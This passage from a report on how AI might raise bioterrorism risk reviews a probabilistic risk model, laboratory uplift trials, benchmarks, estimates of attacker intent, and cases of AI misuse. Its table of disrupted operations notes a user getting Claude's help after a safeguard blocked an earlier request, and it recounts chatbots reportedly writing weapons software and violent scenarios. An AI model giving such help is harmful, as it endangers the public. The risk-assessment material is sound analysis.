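| Others' laboratory success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.69% |
| PhDs' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.81% |
| Intent doubles among science graduates and others | 1.4% |

Only the change for science graduates comes directly from the trial result that defines the AI case, and it accounts for a third of the rise. Righetti inferred the other changes, reasoning that AI good enough to help graduates would also help PhDs, and that more people would try if they knew their chances had improved. The doubling of intent is a guess, but it accounts for almost half of the rise.

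The order of the rows matters because the changes multiply one another. Doubling intent without improving laboratory success would add 0.05 percentage points, compared with the 0.57 it adds at the end of the table. Righetti found the same pattern in expected deaths. They stay below 10,000 a year if only science graduates' laboratory success is raised to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their intent is raised to one per million. With both changes, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

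In the AI case, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These figures are medians of the simulated results, and the averages would be higher. Righetti also considers AI that helps to identify more dangerous pathogens. That raises the annual probability only slightly more, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year, mainly because he assumes that each epidemic would kill 10 million people instead of 2.5 million.

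### How uncertain the result is

The interval for the AI case runs from 0.15% to 13%, a factor of more than 80, and overlaps the baseline's interval. This overlap doesn't show that AI could make no difference, because the two cases share most of their assumptions. Someone who thinks escalation is twice as likely as Righetti does should double both results, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Estimates of how many times AI multiplies the risk can therefore be firmer than estimates of the risk itself, although they still depend on assumptions about laboratory success and intent.

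Righetti had six subject experts and five superforecasters review the model and enter their own values. Their medians were 0.1% for the baseline (interval 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% for the AI case (interval 0.1% to 3.3%), a sixfold rise that is close to his sevenfold one. But the reviewers had read his estimates and reasoning before giving their own, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would have been. Individual answers also varied widely, and for several parameters some reviewers gave ranges that didn't overlap with others'.

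### When one step depends on another

Multiplying the probabilities of each step gives the right answer only if each one applies to the people who have passed the earlier steps. Suppose 5% of science graduates are unusually able, with a 20% chance of passing the laboratory step and a 60% chance of passing the operational step. The other 95% have no chance of passing the laboratory step and an 18% chance of passing the operational step. Across the whole group, the average chance is 1% for the laboratory step and about 20% for the operational step, and multiplying these averages gives 0.2%. The true share who pass both is 0.6%, because everyone who passes the laboratory step comes from the abler 5%, who have a 60% chance of passing the operational step.

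Several reviewers raised this problem with an early draft, and Righetti adjusted for it by judgement instead of adding a formal correlation. He estimated that about 20% of all novices would succeed operationally, and raised the figure for those who had already succeeded in the laboratory. He gives the raised figure as 50% in the text but as 26% and 33% in the tables, so it is unclear how far he raised it. With 50%, the hand calculation gives 0.2% for the baseline and 2.0% for the AI case.

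AI would also change how the steps depend on each other. If 11% of graduates can do the laboratory work instead of 1%, those who succeed are less exceptional and should be worse at the other steps. Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning roughly cancels this out, so he keeps operational success the same in the AI case, even though better planning is half of what defines that case. This simplification is reasonable, but he has no data showing that the two effects are equal.

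The same problem grows as a model divides an event into more steps. As a rough check on laboratory success, Righetti took error rates from other kinds of work. At a 2% error rate, someone has a 13% chance of getting through 100 actions without a mistake. At 8%, his figure for a non-expert, the chance is 0.02%. Raising the error rate fourfold cuts the chance of success by a factor of more than 500. These calculations treat the actions as independent, which makes success look too unlikely. Real people learn from mistakes and try again, and a surgeon who has just completed ten operations is more likely than the average surgeon to succeed at the eleventh.

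Dependence between steps can also lower the risk. Righetti estimates laboratory success for whole groups, but only a few people in each would attempt an attack, and the literature on lone terrorists describes many as incompetent and prone to operational mistakes. If people with the intent are less able than the rest of their group, the model overstates the risk.

### Attackers who choose

The US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment covered 28 biological agents with an event tree, a branching diagram of possible steps with a probability on each branch. Experts supplied the probabilities, including those for what terrorists would decide to do. In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a National Academies committee mainly complained that terrorists, unlike failing machines, may look for whatever the defenders have neglected. It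 argued that an attacker's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input", and wanted models in which terrorists observe the defences and pick the option that best serves their aims.

The committee also found mathematical errors and needless complexity. The tree had a stage for repeated attacks, although a first attack would change every number in the model. Experts had to give a range of probabilities for each branch, when a single expected value would have given the same result. The committee advised the government not to use the assessment for decisions until the department had corrected it. Righetti's model, with six parameters and a public calculator, avoids much of that complexity, but his figure for intent is still an input, not something the model calculates.

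Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give examples of what can go wrong. In one, an attacker must choose between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with 60%. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the toll of one plan to 100,000, or of both to 200,000 each. A defender relying on a conventional analysis would expect plan B and protect only against that. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that he will learn it wouldn't and switch to A. Defending only against B would then save an expected 540,000 lives, while defending against both would save 576,000.

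Another of their examples shows how past success rates can mislead. Type A attacks have succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks only 11%, but both elite and ordinary attackers succeed more often with B. Elite attackers succeed 91% of the time with B and 50% with A, while ordinary attackers succeed 10% of the time with B and 5% with A. A has the better overall record only because elite attackers nearly always chose it. If defenders made A harder and attackers switched to B, each kind of attacker would succeed about twice as often. Righetti's division into three groups partly avoids this problem, but each group still mixes people of very different ability.

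Ezell and colleagues argued in 2010 that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, and that terrorism is no different from other hazards in this respect. They said that intelligence analysts can allow for what terrorists know when estimating how likely an attack is. Brown and Cox replied that such estimates can be worse than useless when the attackers know things that the analysts don't.

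Much of this dispute is about where to put defences, whereas Righetti's model estimates an overall probability before new safeguards. A lone attacker is unlikely to change plans because of that estimate. The objection still applies to intent, because people choose a method partly by how likely it is to work. Righetti acknowledges this when he doubles his figure for intent in the AI case, and he suggests that future work should formally link intent to laboratory success.

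The estimate depends heavily on how much intent responds to better odds. If it didn't respond at all, the AI case would come to 0.8%. If it rose in proportion to laboratory success in every group, so that an elevenfold better chance brought eleven times as many attempts, the result would be more than 6%. Righetti's doubling is closer to the first assumption. That may be right, since someone who wants to kill can use guns or explosives instead, and difficulty may not be the main thing holding people back. But his evidence on past intent comes from a time when few people could expect to succeed.

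### Groups and states outside the model

Righetti focused on individuals and very small groups because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference to them. Because his scope is narrow, he suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI that passes the same tests. It is a lower bound only if his other numbers are about right. If his estimate of intent is ten times too high, for instance, the risks he left out might not make up the difference.

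The omissions affect the multiple as well as the total. Sandberg and Nelson's model suggests that powerful actors are the most likely perpetrators when an attack takes many steps, and Righetti mostly leaves them out. If, for illustration, these actors added 0.3% a year and AI made no difference to them, AI would raise the total from 0.45% to 1.3%. That is a threefold increase instead of a sevenfold one, though the risk added by AI is the same. If AI helped these actors too, the added risk would be larger. A well-funded group that already has a good chance of success has less to gain from AI in the laboratory, but it might use AI to make its weapon deadlier, and expected deaths depend heavily on the severity of an epidemic.

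## Measuring how much AI helps people

Righetti's AI case assumes a ten-point rise in success for science graduates, but he knew of no public laboratory trial that could support that figure. Researchers have since published several laboratory trials, most of them tiny, and he helped run the largest.

Trials in a wet lab, where people handle biological material, provide the most realistic evidence about uplift. Researchers can also study it more cheaply by putting exam questions to a model without involving people (a benchmark), having people write plans for experts to grade, or giving people problems to solve at a computer. The choice of method matters a great deal, because models from the same period have helped novices much more at the computer than in the wet lab.

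### Benchmarks

Expert virologists average 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test that the Forecasting Research Institute used in its survey. Anthropic reported scores of 55% to 59% for three of its newer Claude models in a September 2026 system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks).

The test was most useful while models did worse than experts, because a low score was a good reason to think that a model couldn't help much. A high score is harder to interpret, because the test supplies a clear question written by an expert, while someone working in a lab has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and judge the reply. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking of any evaluation what it measured and which claims that supports. A virology score supports a claim about what a model knows, but there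 is no formula for converting it into people's success rate, which a risk model needs.

Many benchmark questions have also become too easy. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks are no longer informative, but that recent models have improved on difficult tasks thought to matter more for real risk. Averaging scores across easy and hard questions can hide that improvement.

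Models do worse on some newer tests that more closely resemble laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects. They gave each model the records up to the moment of decision, asked for the next step, and graded the answer on 20 to 22 points drawn from what the laboratory decided. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, earned about 41% of the points. Both interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the relevant knowledge. The laboratory's own choice may not always have been the best, so 41% could be slightly too low. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a similar test of 100 routine tasks. It uses raw data because the tidy charts in scientific papers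 may leave out the ambiguity of everyday results.

### Written plans

In the first controlled studies, people planned an imaginary attack and experts graded the plans. A 2024 study by RAND, a policy research institute, found no significant difference between plans made with AI and plans made with the internet alone. OpenAI's study that year tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. AI raised the biologists' accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was large enough to rule out chance. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, calls the evidence from controlled studies of this period limited. The models tested in these studies are now several generations old.

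More recent models have made a clearer difference. For its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The biologists had doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten people who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also wrote significantly better protocols than six people who had only the internet. But even the best protocol had two critical failures, so none would have worked.

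AI thus improved the plans, but none succeeded. Zero successes among 12 people is weak evidence that the success rate is very low, since a true rate of 22% would still give that result one time in 20. The average number of failures is also a poor guide to the success rate. If the 18 points were independent and equally hard, a fall from 6.6 failures to 4.3 would raise the chance of a flawless protocol from about 0.03% to 0.7%, more than 25-fold. Real mistakes cluster in the same people, so the true change would be different, but a trial this small could easily miss a large relative rise in success. Someone with a flawless protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic describes as difficult even for experts.

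Anthropic's later exercises are harder to use in a risk model because they had no comparison group. In one, reported in September, five teams of biologists and AI specialists planned how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease, and graders couldn't reliably distinguish their work from that of the other three. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI largely closed the gap in expertise. That may be right, but every team had AI, so nobody knows how wide the gap would have been without it.

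Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes similar answers from Anthropic's November system card, along with the graders' estimate that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the new model, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model. No submission scored above three out of ten for feasibility. The time saved could still matter if most would-be attackers give up within months, as respondents to Righetti's survey expected.

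### Problems solved at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems to solve at a computer, using either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from mid-2025. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between the two conditions. The other 47 had scientific or technical training, and each typically did one longer programming task. The time limit for the longest task was up to 13 hours.

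Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure instead of successes per attempt. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was about 3.5. The two measures are almost equal when success is rare and differ more as it becomes common. Righetti's model multiplies success rates, so it requires the risk ratio.

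Novices using AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI, so this doesn't mean the novices were more capable than virologists. Models working alone often did better still. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices using AI scored 25%. The novices were evidently not getting all the help available, and practice alone might increase how much AI helps them.

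AI made no clear difference on one virology design task, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the part of the work where AI would have helped most. If so, much of AI's advantage on the other tasks may have come from finding information. But they had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to answer, so the result is hard to interpret.

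### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no wet-lab experience. They tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still appear about a quarter of the time. Each group had one more success at a second attempt, for totals of four and two, although the paper gives the internet group's total as three.

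Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the pilot is a poor guide to what novices can do unaided. It was more useful for showing how AI assistance can fail. An early version of the study used a form of ChatGPT with video and speech, which often gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had no such button. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that people vary too much for significance tests to make sense in such studies, and recommended detailed observation instead. Such observation could help people design safeguards, but estimating a probability requires a success rate, which ten participants are too few to establish.

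Active Site, a research non-profit, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report on 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, who worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured uplift before safeguards. The scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

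Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Three core tasks represented the main skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The team's main measure, registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks.

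| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people completed the core tasks with AI and five without it. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

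The whole trial had only nine successes, so the result depended a lot on which people happened to pass more than one task. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could attempt virus production. If skill at assembling DNA were unrelated to skill at producing the virus, multiplying those two success rates would therefore give roughly the share who completed all three core tasks. That calculation gives 2.9% with AI and 2.2% without. The real shares were about twice as high with AI and three times as high without, because the same people tended to succeed at both. This dependence makes it risky to multiply average success rates in a risk model. In this trial, multiplying the rates puts the AI group ahead, even though a smaller share of that group actually completed all three tasks.

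Most of the other results point to a small benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who stalls early in a task misses all its later steps. Their statistical model, which accounts for how far each person got, gives an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

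Hong and colleagues then fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. The model uses results from the other tasks to help estimate the effect on a task with few successes, and it allows for differences in ability between participants. For a typical task of this sort, the estimated risk ratio is 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.) For completing all three core tasks, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers devised this analysis after low success rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves somewhat less trust. But it uses far more of the data, and a modest benefit fits the step-by-step results better than no benefit does.

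AI gave participants a 3.5-fold gain on computer tasks in Zhang's study and perhaps a 1.4-fold gain on lab work in Active Site's. Both groups used many of the same models, so better AI can't explain the difference, and the kind of work is the more likely reason.

### What the trial could have detected

Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and at those rates about 75 people in each group would have been enough. Forecasters also expected more successes than there were. The number of people needed in each group to detect a change in the success rate from p₁ to p₂ is roughly

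n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the calculation is

n = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 317

The trial had a quarter of that number. Active Site used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit and needs about 250. The required number depends heavily on the starting rate and on the size of the change.

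| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 13.2% | about 320 |
| 6.6% | 16.6% | about 160 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% | 11% | about 85 |

The last row shows the change that Righetti's AI case assumes for science graduates. A trial of Active Site's size could detect an increase that large but would probably miss a doubling. Hong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, calculating that they had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of two, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of three, which would raise it to about 17%.

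The main result is therefore weak evidence against a doubling but fairly good evidence against a rise of ten points. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups, rather than the ratio, runs from ten points worse with AI to seven points better. On these tasks, the models of mid-2025 had almost certainly not reached the level that Righetti's AI case describes.

His case, however, involves harder work over a longer time. He assumed three months, while the trial's 156 hours equal about four weeks of full-time work. The trial's virus can't replicate by itself, and Active Site describes it as simpler to build than influenza. The laboratory also supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of completing one project from start to finish. Harder work would presumably lower success in both groups and leave less room for a ten-point gap, while more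 time could widen the gap.

The measured ratio can also be used in the hand calculation from Righetti's model. If AI multiplies laboratory success by 1.42 for everyone without a biology doctorate and changes nothing else, the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.17% to 0.20%. At the top of the credible interval, it reaches 0.26%. Gains could build up over several tasks, but three successive gains of 1.42 multiply to only 2.9, which gives a probability of 0.27%. The model's AI case puts the probability at 1.4%. An argument that the AI models of mid-2025 raised the risk that far has to rely on the parts of Righetti's model that the trial didn't test, such as the effect of AI on intent or on people with doctorates.

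### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Hong and colleagues considered two explanations for why models that outscore virologists helped novices so little. Novices may be unable to recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. They may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. However, people who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that people learn some laboratory skills better by watching than by reading. Over the weeks, the AI group came to think AI was helping them less, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

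A later study by SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often been wrong. It concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a set, which required only a computer, and then assemble them by hand. According to the original analysis, 56 people had asked for the right materials. Only 12 completed the task, so the success rate at the bench appeared to be 21%, and lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

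Many of those 56 people had asked for several pieces, some right and some wrong. According to their notebooks, only 33 used the right ones in their last attempt, and only 29 of these also used a suitable method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the original figure. Rodriguez and colleagues call this the highest the rate could be, because the others might have failed at the bench even with the right pieces and method. People who choose correctly may also be more careful at the bench.

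If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, which is a generous assumption, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That would have doubled the success rate from 16% to 32%. If the share of the AI group that succeeded at all three core tasks had also doubled, it would have been about 10%, compared with 6.6% without AI, a difference probably too small for the trial to detect. Wrong advice therefore explains much of the AI group's poor result on this task, but correcting it might not have changed the trial's main finding.

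According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written requests much better. The measured ratio of 1.42 is therefore probably too low for current models. The size of the gap is unknown, because better advice doesn't translate directly into a higher success rate. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

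Their findings also bear on an older dispute about tacit knowledge. Some hold that laboratory biology depends so much on skills learned through practice that written advice, however good, removes only a minor obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists' roundtable listed tacit knowledge among the things people need besides a plausible answer, and the popularity of YouTube in the trial fits that view. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse don't require it. The basic skills are not rare, since American universities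 awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone.

The trial supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. Researchers had expected growing human cells to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge, yet 55% of novices managed it with only the internet. The trial gives more mixed support to their wider argument that inexperience is a weak defence. Of the 29 people with a workable plan for the DNA task, 17 didn't complete it. No more than 18% of either group produced the virus, even though the team lowered the pass mark fivefold after the trial (before learning who had used AI). Some of those who failed might have succeeded with more practice, but eight weeks is too short to tell. The two SecureBio articles also don't independently support each other, because Mak is an author of both.

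Current models also seem weakest at the kind of judgement that both sides regard as a barrier. In Reilly and colleagues' test, models struggled to choose the next experiment. Anthropic's September reviewers found estimates wrong by a factor of ten or more. The company observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. AI may therefore help a novice learn routine work faster but still leave them stuck when something unusual goes wrong. None of these studies measured how often that would happen in a real attempt to make a dangerous virus.

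### People who already have training

No published wet-lab trial has yet measured how much AI helps experts. This is a serious gap for Righetti's model, in which people with biology doctorates account for most of the baseline risk. Righetti assumes that AI would double their laboratory success, and the evidence from novices can't confirm or refute that.

AI may help people with some training either more or less than it helps novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. The biologists in OpenAI's 2024 study gained more than the students, though the difference may have been due to chance. But several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic thought that it helped users most in the areas they knew least about. One of them warned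 that this could be an illusion, since people find it hard to spot errors outside their own field.

In a 2026 post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Righetti explains that trials with experts are difficult because expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer oversight because the results could be dangerous. Even the novice trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and developers released four new leading models during it. He suggests running large trials about every six months to check what the benchmarks imply. Most of the costs are fixed, so testing an additional model is fairly cheap once the participants are in place.

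An effect would be easier to detect in a trial with experts, because more of them would succeed. By the same formula, detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 40% would take only about 80 people per group, roughly the size of the novice trial. But the organisers would have to persuade about 160 biologists with doctorates to spend weeks in someone else's laboratory, half of them without AI.

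## Estimating how many people would try

In Righetti's model, doubling the share of people who would attempt an attack raises the risk as much as doubling the share who could carry one out. Researchers can test skill by giving volunteers a laboratory and a task, but they can't run a similar trial of intent, and people who plan mass murder usually hide it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a study of how smaller wars might affect the dangers from AI, divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into attempt rate, success rate and severity. It describes a rise in the success rate as likely or probable, but assigns lower confidence to a rise in attempts.

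### Intent in past cases

In Righetti's model, an attempt means at least a month's effort. Rose Hadshar, who did some of the analysis for his report, looked for terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2024 that might have wanted to cause an epidemic. She found one strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones, and counted the seven as about 2.5 cases.

Righetti also estimated how many Americans hold beliefs that might justify causing an epidemic, such as a hatred of humanity, and how often people with other extreme beliefs act on them violently. He based the group sizes partly on online forums, where some members are surely not serious. The table compares the results with the values in his model, in people per billion, so 0.03 per million becomes 30.

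| Basis of the estimate | People per billion who would try each year |
|---|---|
| Extremist beliefs | 0.5 |
| Past terrorist groups | 2 |
| Plots to assassinate a US president | 2.5 |
| Overall estimate in Righetti's appendix | 1 (range 0.2 to 20) |
| Righetti's model: people without a science degree | 10 |
| Righetti's model: science graduates | 30 |
| Righetti's model: biology PhDs | 300 |
| Survey of experts and forecasters: science graduates | 100 |
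| Survey of experts and forecasters: biology PhDs | 10,000 |

The model's values are far higher than those in the appendix of the same report, partly, it seems, because of an error in the rate of assassination plots. The main text gives this rate as 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million people a year. The appendix counts the same 32 plots among an average of 175 million American adults since the Second World War, which is about 13 billion person-years, or one plot per 400 million person-years. The main text appears to have used 400 million as the total number of person-years, which makes its rate about 30 times too high.

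This makes a large difference to the estimated effect of AI. Suppose everyone without a biology doctorate had the appendix's rate of one per billion, doubling to two with AI, and nothing else in the model changed. AI would raise the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.12% to 0.3%, instead of from 0.17% to 1.4%.

The higher rates could still be right if most attempts never become public. Public sources list about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, roughly 0.3 a year. Some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people with such intentions is above ten a year, more than 30 times as many. But ricin is much easier to make than a virus, so it may attract more people. At the rates in Righetti's model, there would have been more than 140 serious attempts between 1970 and 2024 if population and intent had stayed constant, but Hadshar found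 at most seven. Unless about 19 in every 20 attempts left no public trace, the model's rates are too high.

The survey's estimates are no more reliable. The median estimate for PhDs implies that this small group alone would make 1.5 attempts a year, more than 30 times Righetti's figure. Two respondents gave answers implying that one person in 1,000 would try. Righetti found such numbers absurd and suspected that some respondents had misread the question.

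### How long plotters keep going

Many people who start will give up before they could succeed. Hadshar used public reports to estimate how long past plots lasted. She looked at 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 14 plots by lone attackers since 2001, mostly with explosives.

| Share still going after | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
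| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear plots | 46% | 38% | 23% | 8% |
| Lone attackers | 67% | 33% | 7% | 7% |
| Righetti's estimate | 32% | 16% | 8% | 4% |

Righetti estimates that, of the people who put in one month, about half drop out with each doubling of effort, so the share still going after *t* months is roughly 1/t. He gives a 90% range of 35% to 70% for the share who remain after each doubling. The differences compound, so the share still going after a year could be from 2% to 30%.

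The evidence for the rule is weak. The 8% and 7% in the last column each represent a single plot. Police ended many of the plots with arrests, so those plotters might have continued for longer. But people who lost interest after a few weeks rarely appear in any record. Righetti also compared the curve with how long people stick to diets and New Year's resolutions, which is a reasonable check on its shape but provides little evidence about terrorists.

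If the rule is about right, AI could produce more successful attacks without giving anybody new the wish to attack. Righetti imagines ten people willing to work for a month, two of whom would continue for three months. One month allows a single try with a 10% chance of success, and three months allow three tries with a 50% chance overall. The expected number of successes is

8 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.50 = 1.8

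If AI lets everyone fit three tries into the first month, the figure becomes 10 × 0.50 = 5. More generally, under the 1/t rule, halving the time a project takes doubles the share of people who last long enough to finish it. Righetti already includes perseverance in his figures for laboratory success, so treating this gain as a rise in intent would count it twice.

### What Anthropic found

The companies that run AI models can see some attempts that police and researchers can't. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biology cases and six involving conventional weapons. Anthropic does not say whether each project would have gone ahead without its Claude models. The last column gives the most likely answer, based on the skills and equipment people already had.

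| Project | What Claude contributed | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Making a virus more transmissible, at a military institute | Editing of research documents, after a safeguard had blocked help with the grant application | Yes |
| Adapting an animal virus to mammals | Study planning, data analysis and writing, from weaker models | Yes |
| Studying how a virus evades immunity | A complete grant application in about an hour | Yes, with more work |
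| Cataloguing animal venoms | A catalogue and software to design related molecules | Unclear |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Computational design and progress reports | Unclear |
| Guided rockets and missiles, Yemen | Guidance software, in place of human engineers | Probably, but more slowly |
| Anti-torpedo system, China | Technical specifications and a proposal of over 200 pages | Yes, with more work |
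| Attack drone swarm, Russia | Much of the core software | Unclear |
| Software for suppressing air defences, China | About 16 software modules | Probably, but more slowly |
| Buying restricted goods, Russia | Supplier searches and paperwork | Yes, with more work |
| Intelligence on energy weapons, China | Research and briefings | Yes |

In most of these cases Claude saved labour for people who already knew their field. The Yemeni group may have gained the most, because it used several copies of Claude as a small engineering team. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

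None of the biology cases would count as an attempt in Righetti's model. The people involved were working scientists, most with links to state institutions, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that nobody was announcing a plan to kill everyone "in a comic book kind of way" (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). The same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon, and some of the scientists may not know what their results are for. Anthropic notes that thousands of researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed their work was basic or defensive science.

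In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, biosecurity specialist David Stiefel concludes that there is now clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. The rocket and drone cases support that conclusion. The biology cases support the weaker claim that people are using AI for potentially dangerous research and that some of them hide what they are doing. Anthropic itself says these cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat. They are more relevant to states and accidents, which Righetti left out, than to lone attackers.

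### Attackers who used chatbots

Police and court records cover people who clearly intended violence, though almost always with ordinary weapons. In February 2026 a shooter attacked a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to the lawsuit described in CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*, ChatGPT helped with 3D-printing a gun part and generated elaborate scenarios of mass shootings. If that is accurate, ChatGPT may have increased the shooter's desire to attack as well as their ability to do so, and a trial of laboratory skill would not detect the effect on desire. But these are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and they can't establish whether the shooting would have happened without ChatGPT.

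Other cases give even less reason to think that AI was decisive. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) lists the New Orleans attack of 1 January 2025, in which a man killed 14 people. He had used Meta's AI-enabled smart glasses in preparing and carrying out the attack, but his main weapon was a truck, and an ordinary camera could have done much of what the glasses did. In October 2026 police in Sydney charged a man who had allegedly discussed with Claude shooting people at a childcare centre. Interpol had flagged the chats, according to Singh's *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans* (2026). The chatbot's known effect in this case was to expose an alleged plan, and a court has yet to decide whether the man meant it.

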